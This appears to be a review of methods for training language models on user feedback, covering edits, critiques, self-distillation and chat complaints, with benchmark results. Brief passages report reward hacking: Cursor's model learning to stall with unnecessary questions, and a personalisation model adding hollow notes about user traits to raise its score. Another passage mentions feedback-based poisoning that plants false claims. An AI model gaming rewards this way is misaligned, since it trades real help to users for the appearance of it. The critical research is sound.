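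*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score every sentence of both answers on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Its loss pairs the best sentences of the preferred answer with the worst sentences of the rejected one, and uses the scores to weight each sentence. The gains over DPO were usually small. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 25.9 to 27.0 percent, with a margin of error of about two points. Scoring sentences only on helpfulness gave 26.7 percent, so the other four qualities made little difference.

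A model can also supply the weights itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, show the model both answers and ask which is better. They then measure its attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, at the moment it gives its verdict. Tokens that receive more attention get more weight in the loss:

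$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,|y_w|\sum_t a_w^t \log\frac{\pi(y_w^t\mid x,y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x,y_w^{<t})} - \beta\,|y_l|\sum_t a_l^t \log\frac{\pi(y_l^t\mid x,y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x,y_l^{<t})}\right)\right]$$

The weights a^t add up to 1 within each answer, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If every token has the same weight, 1/|y|, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. In a 100-token email, a token with a weight of 0.05 counts five times as much as it would in DPO.

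With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 49.0 to 60.8 percent, but it scored slightly below DPO on Arena-Hard, at 52.1 percent to DPO's 54.0. With a less thoroughly trained version of Llama, it brought a large gain on Arena-Hard and a slight loss on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models.

Such weights reflect what the model treats as important when it compares two answers, which may differ from the person's reasons for choosing one. The most heavily weighted tokens included "Yes", "No" and "False", which matter in almost any answer. If the student chose an email because it had the right day, the model might give extra weight to "Thursday" or to the polite greeting she disliked.

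## Learning from the edits users make

When the student corrects a draft herself, developers can see exactly which words she changed. She does this without being paid because she needs a usable email, so writing assistants and coding tools can collect many edits as people work.

### One correction, three signals

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "The seminar is on Friday." and she changes the day. A developer can train on this correction in three ways, which Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse side by side. To see how they differ, count each word and the full stop as a token, and suppose the model gives the corrected sentence these probabilities:

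| Token | The | seminar | is | on | Thursday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In place of "Thursday", the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.6.

The corrected sentence can serve as a target for SFT, as edited drafts did in DITTO. Its loss, the sum of −log p over its six tokens, is 4.24. The word she changed, "Thursday", contributes 2.30, over half of the total. But training also reinforces the five tokens she merely left alone.

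The edit also shows that she prefers the new sentence to the old one, which makes a pair for DPO. The four words before the day are the same in both sentences, so they cancel, and the full stop nearly does. Before training, the loss is 0.69, as it is for any pair. Suppose training raises "Thursday" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers "Friday" from 0.6 to 0.3. With β = 0.1, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(0.1\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}-0.1\log\frac{0.3}{0.6}\right)=-\log\sigma(0.21)=0.59$$

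Finally, the size of the edit can be measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. Here it is 1, or 0.17 after dividing by the six tokens in the draft. A developer can train a model to predict this distance for any draft, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write drafts with a low predicted distance.

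The edit cost is the coarsest of these signals because it is one number for the whole draft. It also doesn't reflect how much each change mattered to her. Deleting "I hope this message finds you well." has an edit cost of 8, although getting the day wrong in the draft would do more harm. A draft she sends unchanged has an edit cost of zero and can be used as an SFT target, but DPO learns nothing from it because the two texts are identical.

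### Where each signal falls short

Misra and colleagues first train a model on a log of requests, drafts and edited versions. The model then answers new requests and the user edits each answer. The aim is to keep the total amount of editing low.

To prove anything about this, they need an assumption about how edits relate to what the user wants. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user turns answer y into y′. Let π* be the ideal policy, meaning the one with the best trade-off between a low edit cost and staying close to the original model. They assume that

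$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^{*}(y'\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy writes the terse email four times as often as the stuffy one, the student will change the stuffy email into the terse one four times as often as the reverse. The researchers derive from this that edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using the edits in DPO.

The assumption suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. The ideal policy stays close to the original model, so it gives at least a small probability to anything that model might write. But the student would never change the right day to the wrong one, so the ideal policy would have to give the wrong day a probability of zero.

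Misra and colleagues also assume that each edit has a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible answer. Editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's answers and the best possible ones. If γ is 0.3, up to 70 percent of the gap could remain.

The weakness of SFT is that it trains the model to copy the edited answers, including any flaws the user left in them, and training on more edits doesn't fix this. If the student corrects the day but doesn't bother to remove the greeting, the model learns to include the greeting.

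DPO learns the direction of the change, so in principle it can improve on the edited text. But it depends on the assumption about how people edit, and on a log that covers the kinds of answer the trained model might give. Reinforcement learning on the cost doesn't need that assumption, but it needs accurate cost predictions and an original model that already writes good answers fairly often.

One remedy is to add the SFT and DPO losses together. Another is to train several models and let users' edits decide between them. For this, Misra and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. After trying each model once, it answers request number t with the model that has the lowest value of

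$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

C is the model's total edit cost so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has used that model, and α controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that at request 100, one model has an average edit cost of 0.35 over 80 uses and another has 0.45 over 5 uses. With α = 0.2, their values are 0.30 and 0.26, so the algorithm tries the second model again, because five uses are too few to rule it out.

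The researchers tested these methods on summaries and emails, using Llama 3.1 8B as the model and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, to simulate the user. The simulated user's hidden preferences depended on the source document, for example bullet points for one kind and questions and answers for another. A "strong" user edited for all the relevant preferences, while a "weak" user edited for only some of them each time. Training used 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails.

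The table gives the average edit cost over 200 new requests, always from a strong user. A cost of 1 means the user made as many changes as there were tokens in the draft. The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user in training | Emails, strong user in training | Emails, weak user in training | Largest gap |
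|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough but barely helped when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training.

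The researchers favour the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case gap, 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the combined losses. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the combined losses gave a lower cost in three of the four settings. The results were similar when a different model simulated the user at test time. The evidence is therefore stronger for using each edit as both a target and a preference than for choosing the bandit over the combined losses.

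Misra and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement-learning method because it was too hard to implement. DPO and the combined losses produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the costs.

### Rewarding the words that changed

An edit can also train a reward model that scores individual words. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, proposed asking annotators to take the worse answer from an ordinary comparison and improve it with as few changes as possible. Their reward model gives every token a score, r_t, and the reward for an answer is the average of these scores. If the unchanged words keep the same scores after the edit, the two versions of the seminar sentence differ in reward by

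$$\frac{r_{\text{Thursday}}-r_{\text{Friday}}}{6}$$

Training the reward model on this pair can therefore only raise the score of "Thursday" or lower the score of "Friday". Reinforcement learning then gives each token its own score instead of giving one reward at the end.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model, was the annotator in the experiments. Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-7B won 46.5 percent of comparisons after ordinary RLHF and 51.2 percent after training on edited pairs with a single reward per answer. Adding token rewards raised this to 51.6 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

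Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the edited pairs, though the token rewards cut reinforcement learning time from four hours to two. Because Claude both made the edits and judged the results, the win rates may partly show that the model had learned Claude's preferences. CH-Wang and colleagues also found little gain from finer detail when a model rewrote marked passages, since breaking the rewrite into small steps added little to training on the edited pairs.

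### Describing the preference in words

An assistant can learn from edits without any training. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework called PRELUDE, in which a language model infers a written description of what the user wants. Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each request as follows:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the descriptions it stored with them.
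2. The language model merges these into one description, which CIPHER adds to the prompt.
3. The model writes a draft, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

After a few emails to her advisor, the description stored for the student might be "brief, no pleasantries, request first". For a letter to a journal editor, the system should retrieve a different description.

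Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The table shows the total number of tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
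| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using a single description for every kind of document made the summaries worse than no learning, because what suited one document was wrong for the next. The last row shows that GPT-4 could follow a correct description well, so most of the remaining editing came from not finding the right one. In the summaries the researchers examined, the most common failure was misreading an edit, such as not noticing that the user wanted a shorter text.

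In a small test, three people edited summaries to fit preferences they had been given. They left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent when the model had the true preference.

A written description has advantages over new weights. The student can read "no greetings", see that it is too broad and change it to "no greetings to my advisor". Google's ConstitutionMaker offered the same kind of control, but users had to give feedback deliberately. A written description also saves the developer from training and storing separate weights for each person. Gao and colleagues add that fine-tuning can invalidate the safety testing done before a model's release.

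The assistant misses anything the description leaves out. "Casual, with slang" describes the participant in the DITTO study who wrote a rambling message about *Tenet*, but it would fit thousands of other people. Training on the person's own text can pick up habits that neither the person nor the model could describe.

Neither of these experiments measures that loss. The simulated users' preferences began as short written descriptions, such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing", so words could capture them completely. Misra and colleagues used the same kind of preferences, so their experiment could not show the main advantage of training.

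### Corrections that have nothing to do with taste

Simulated users edit to satisfy a stated preference, but real users also correct facts. Some of the best evidence of this comes from hospitals, where many clinicians now edit notes that AI drafts from recordings of consultations. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages by 73 clinicians in California. Tests and procedures featured in 40 percent of the passages, symptoms in 30 percent and medication in 27 percent. One clinician, for instance, replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg". Only 7 percent of the passages involved tone or degree of certainty. Edits to emails presumably include fewer factual corrections than edits to medical notes, but the student's change of day is one.

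A factual correction is useful for training only if the model could have got the fact right. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied notes from 30,000 consultations and estimated that over 45 percent contained an edit that the model's input didn't support. For example, the clinician might have added a test result that nobody mentioned during the recording. The estimate is rough, since it rests on automatic labels and a manual check of 20 notes.

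Training on these edits teaches a model to supply details it has no evidence for. For example, if the student never told the assistant when the seminar was, SFT on "Thursday" trains the model to guess the day.

Jeong and colleagues measured the damage with partly artificial data. They had small models summarise hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match what clinicians had written. SFT on the edited summaries made the models' content more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the benefit and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases, but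 better supported than that of the model trained on filtered edits in only one.

The researchers also tried to separate edits that any clinician would want from those that reflected one clinician's habits, which was much harder. Their automatic labels matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on just 16. A developer who wants to train a shared model on the student's edits would face the same problem in deciding whether other users would also want the greeting deleted.

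Users may edit a draft for reasons unrelated to the text itself. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians said they cut wordy passages or wanted notes that didn't "read like a transcript". Others restructured notes because the draft didn't fit their record system's layout.

### Drafts that people leave alone or throw away

People also differ greatly in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Edit distance therefore partly measures a person's habits, and if a developer pools everyone's edits, the heaviest editors will have the most influence on the combined edit distance.

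An unchanged draft isn't necessarily a good one either. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the replies contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each of them. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Such a draft would count as acceptable under all three training signals. SFT would copy the error, the edit cost would be zero, and DPO would have no pair to learn from.

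When a draft is bad enough, people delete it instead of editing it. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked 5,831 pieces of AI-written code that 1,141 programmers had accepted into their files. The programmers abandoned 31 percent of them within 15 minutes, and 21 percent of first edits removed the code. Most pieces ended up almost intact or gone. The code came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so programmers may abandon less of what current models write.

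A deletion shows that the code was unwanted, but not what would have been better. Using the deletion as an SFT target would teach the model to write nothing. These data also leave out suggestions that programmers never accepted, and there may be many of them. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites one company where programmers accepted about a third of suggestions.

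Doctors' replies to patients have a similar gap. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the replies that AI drafted for them. But the system also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily a bad one.

Even when people make an edit, models can misread it. Liang and colleagues showed models the original code and a programmer's first edit, and asked them to predict the final version. On 15 test problems, the best model scored 0.71 out of 1. Of the leading models' failures, 71 percent came from undoing the programmer's change and going back to something like the original. This is a poor sign for methods, such as CIPHER, that rely on a model to explain edits, though the test was small and used code, not prose.

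Developers already train on this kind of behaviour. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns its users' reactions into rewards and produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's account, the model's changes remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often as a result. But the model also learned to put off changes by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject a change it hasn't made. An email assistant trained only to reduce edit distance could learn to do the same, because a student who gets a question instead of a draft has nothing to edit.

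## Learning from written critiques and follow-up messages

In a written critique such as "Too formal, and the seminar is on Thursday", the student gives reasons that a model would have to infer from an edit, but doesn't supply the new wording. A developer has to turn the critique into a target text, a reward or a set of token probabilities before it can change the model's weights.

### Rewriting an answer to fit a critique

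The most direct approach is to have a model apply the critique and then train on the result, as Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) did in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. This later became known as imitation learning from language feedback. Their task was to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, in three steps:

1. InstructGPT summarised a post, and a researcher wrote a critique of the summary. With the post, the summary and the critique in its prompt, the model then wrote 20 revisions.
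2. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the critique, because a critique often describes what the better text would contain. It measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. SFT trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

With only 100 critiques, the trained model's summaries won 51 percent of comparisons with summaries by the people who had written the posts. A model trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries won 44 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the two trained models may not differ much. The critiques had a clearer effect on the revisions. When the model was given the critique, 72 percent of the chosen revisions addressed at least one point from it, compared with 15 percent when the model revised without it.

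Only the largest models of the time could use critiques. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence. The two models with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 36 and 39 percent of the time. Models with about 7 billion parameters managed less than 9 percent, and the smallest managed 1 or 2 percent. Much smaller models can now revise their work usefully, and most later experiments use models with about 8 billion parameters.

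### Answering well without the critique

When the student asks for next week's email, the model has to write a good first draft without a critique, and practice at revising doesn't necessarily teach that. Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model on pairs of attempts, with a critique between them. The second attempts improved, but on most tasks the first attempts were no better than if the model had never received critiques.

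Their first solution is a form of self-distillation. The model answers a prompt x₀ with y₀, receives a critique, and writes a second answer y₁ with all of this in its prompt. Training then changes the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone, as if the model had written the better answer without help. The size and direction of the change depend on

$$A = R(x_0, y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x_0, y_0^{\,j})$$

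where R is the reward and the last term is the average reward of N first attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right, and every second attempt is. If training compared the second attempts with one another, as GRPO does, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing. Compared with the first attempts, each scores 0.75.

The model wrote y₁ with the critique in view but has to learn to write it without one. The textbook correction for this mismatch multiplies each answer's effect by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), where x₁ is the longer prompt that includes the critique. Over a long answer this ratio becomes extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 5 percent less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. A few unusual answers get enormous weights instead. Song and colleagues left the correction out. This biases the result slightly, but training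 was more stable and the final models were better. They also tried using SFT to copy the successful second attempts, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method. It did worse, partly because the model learned nothing from second attempts that failed.

Their other solution is to train the model, alongside reinforcement learning, to predict the critique its answer received. SFT raises the probability the model gives to that critique when shown the prompt and the answer. The model can therefore learn from every failed attempt, which matters most when successes are so rare that rewards alone provide almost no signal. After training, the model can also criticise and revise its own drafts, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

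The table shows first-attempt scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Knights and Knaves contains logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, Binary Matrix contains puzzles about grids of zeros and ones, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. A model grades the two writing tests on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Critiques, ordinary reinforcement learning | Critiques, self-distillation | Critiques, predicting them |
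|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The methods produced very large gains on Knights and Knaves, but gains of only two to four points on MATH500. They helped most when the test resembled the training tasks. In the puzzles, a critique could also stop the model from repeating the same mistake, such as answering that every problem was impossible.

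To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with only a statement of whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did much worse, so the model had benefited from the explanations and not just from a second try.

However, Qwen3-235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the one in training, wrote all of these critiques. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's ability at puzzles and mathematics, passed on through its critiques. The results also don't show how many critiques a person would have to write, or whether human critiques would work as well.

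Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, used critiques to fit answers to individual users' needs, which is closer to the student's problem. They first trained a model with an ordinary reward model, which gave each answer a single score. The trained model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the score a lot but barely improved the answer. An email assistant might similarly learn to end every draft with a remark about how concise it is.

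The researchers then used a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The model being trained revises its answer to fit the critique, and reinforcement learning uses both versions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 64 percent against GPT-4o, compared with about 53 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. AI models again supplied the critiques, this time for written user profiles, so the result shows that a model can adapt to a person who has been described, but adapting to the student's unstated tastes would be harder.

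### Turning a comment into credit for each word

These methods all need the model to write a new answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which uses only the original answer. The model recomputes the probability of each token in that answer with the feedback in its prompt, and the change in probability becomes the token's credit.

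In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which is correct, but the user replies, "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the answer should now be `range(1, n)`. When the model recomputes the probability of each token in its code with this comment in context, most tokens are about as likely as before, but the ones that extend the range to include n are much less likely.

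Reinforcement learning calls this kind of credit an advantage. For token t of attempt i, GRPO and SDPO calculate it as follows:

$$A^{\mathrm{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j \qquad\qquad A^{\mathrm{SDPO}}_{i,t}(\hat y) = \log\frac{\pi(\hat y \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi(\hat y \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, G is the number of attempts in the group and f_i is the feedback. The GRPO formula doesn't vary with t, so every token of an answer gets the same credit. The SDPO formula gives a separate value to each token ŷ that could come next, including ones the model didn't write.

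Suppose that after `n` the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.05, and that the comment changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The plus sign gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, and the bracket gets log(0.8/0.05), or +2.8. Training therefore makes the mistaken plus sign less likely at that position and the correct bracket more likely.

The student's comment about the seminar would work the same way. It would make "Friday" less likely and "Thursday" more likely, although she hadn't marked either word. A comment on the whole draft can therefore be as precise as a marked span about where the change belongs, if the model correctly identifies which words the comment concerns.

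Running the model over an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one, because the computer can process all the tokens at once. But the same model is both teacher and student, and training eventually breaks down if the teacher is always the latest version. The researchers therefore used a teacher that changes more slowly.

### Gains that disappear on new problems

The main test of SDPO used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. As feedback, the model received error messages, failed tests and its own correct solution if it had already solved the problem in another attempt. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

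To separate the benefit of detailed feedback from the benefit of assigning credit to particular tokens, the researchers also tested a version that averaged the credit over all the tokens in an answer. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both properties seemed to help. The two main sources of feedback also worked better together than alone. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9 percent with only the programs' output, 42.6 percent with only the model's own solutions, and 48.3 percent with both.

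All these figures have a serious weakness because the original experiment trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*. Training used only half of the test cases for each problem, but a program that passes those will usually pass the rest. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead under these conditions, then trained models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on the new problems.

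| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they trained on. After SDPO, the models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than after GRPO, another sign of memorising. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO with the two Qwen models after about 160 updates, twice as many as in the original comparison. The experiment that separated detail from location used the same 131 problems, so it can't show that either property helps with new problems.

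The original researchers had also found that SDPO caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO. Average scores on other benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues found much larger losses with SDPO when they trained Qwen3-8B on questions from one science and tested it on three other sciences and on the use of software tools. SDPO lowered average accuracy in the subjects the model hadn't been trained on by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by 1 or 2.

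### When a better-informed teacher doesn't help

Self-distillation is based on the assumption that a model gives better guidance when its prompt contains extra information. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this with a related method for mathematics, in which the teacher is a copy of the model with a worked solution in its prompt. They replaced the solution with one to a different problem, or removed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1 percent on three competitions before training. After training, it averaged 65.0 percent when the teacher had the right solution, 65.1 percent when it had the wrong one and 65.3 percent when it had none. The small gain therefore didn't come from the information in the solution.

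Feedback from a teacher model that has been given the answer may even harm the student. Because the teacher has the answer, it gives low probabilities to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps", and training makes the student less likely to use them. But a model working on a hard problem often writes these words just before it identifies a mistake or tries another approach. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that this kind of feedback can make models that reason at length worse at searching for a solution.

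In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this work in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) identify the main failure as collapse, a gradual narrowing of the lines of reasoning a model can produce. They suggest controlling it by adjusting which tokens count most, what the teacher sees, and how the teacher's influence changes during training.

The feedback given to the teacher can make a large difference. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a full reference solution with a critique that went through the model's own reasoning step by step. The critique led to scores 5.27 points higher than the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO with only a right-or-wrong reward. It changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had gone wrong. A reference solution may take a different route, so the teacher could penalize good steps.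 If so, "this sentence is too formal" might be a better training signal for the student's assistant than one of her old emails, at least for correcting a particular draft.

These failures come from tasks with right answers, and some of them matter less for writing. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) lists merely stylistic shifts among the known weaknesses of such teachers. A change of style is disappointing in mathematics, but it is what a user wants after complaining that an email sounds stuffy. Adhinarta and colleagues also limit their conclusions to tasks with checkable answers.

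### Complaints in ordinary conversation

People often criticise chatbots' answers without meaning to train them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, extended SDPO to such conversations by treating the user's next message as the feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes but adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains. When the probabilities of the words in that answer are recomputed with the complaint in the model's context, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them.

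In another example, close to the student's situation, a user asks for a short, friendly email to a teammate and then asks for a formal version. "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" all receive strongly negative credit. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic question, 27 times 4, the credit is close to zero throughout the email. The method therefore needs no separate program to decide which messages are feedback.

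For the main experiment, the researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of real chats in which users expressed dissatisfaction, asked for changes or otherwise reacted to an answer. They also tried a random sample of the same size from WildChat, the larger collection that WildFeedback came from. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
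|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (difficult requests) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the conversations contain plenty of feedback, scores improve slightly on every test. With random conversations, the gains nearly disappear, though few scores get worse. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult requests. The answers in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so the users were complaining about another model's mistakes. Complaints about the trained model's own answers might be more useful.

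The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. A simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries commented on each of the model's answers. After 50 comments, the adapted model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95 percent. The adapted model did at least as well as a model whose prompt contained the full description of the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

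In the first of these tests, the same model simulated the user and acted as the judge, working from the same short description, so these win rates are probably higher than a real person would give. Fifty comments is also a lot for one student, who might need a year to write her advisor fifty emails. But like her edits, the comments would take no extra effort.

A comment can also contain both a verdict and a direction. "No, put the request first" tells the model that the draft was wrong and how to fix it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains AI agents on both parts, using a single score for the verdict and token-by-token credit for the direction. In its experiments, the combination worked better than either part alone.

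### Noisy, mistaken and manipulative users

Earlier research on users' comments was less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when a strong model rewrote a weaker model's answer to address a user's complaint, the rewrite wasn't necessarily better than an answer the strong model wrote from scratch. Training on such feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

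Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was partly at fault. They took answers that real users had complained about and had two models revise them, with and without the complaint. A stronger model then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that passed this check from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one.

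Next, a judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. An AI judge can therefore miss what the user cared about. In a separate test with planted errors, a model was also worse at judging answers to questions where it couldn't have found the error without feedback. These results suggest that AI critics can't fully replace users' own comments.

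The figures for real complaints are rough, because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance. For the planted errors, agreement was 0.81. Feedback also raised success rates on these errors, from 86 to 96 percent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 percent for the smaller one.

A user can also be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that their method trains a model to maximise the reward of the user in the conversation. This suits the student in matters of taste, such as how formal the greeting should be. But if she misremembers the date and "corrects" a draft that had it right, the method will discourage the correct date just as readily as a greeting she dislikes. It will also discourage an accurate answer if a user objects to it because it is unwelcome.

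Some users may mislead a model deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's ordinary ratings can plant lasting false claims in a model that learns from user feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback. They suggest, but didn't test, adding principles to the prompt in which the model rereads its answer, so that it would interpret the user's message in light of them.

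### A comment that changes too much

A sincere comment can make a model's answers worse for other users if the model applies it too widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The comment is useful for that person, but others who ask for pasta may want cheese. The study used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9 percent of them as ones that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

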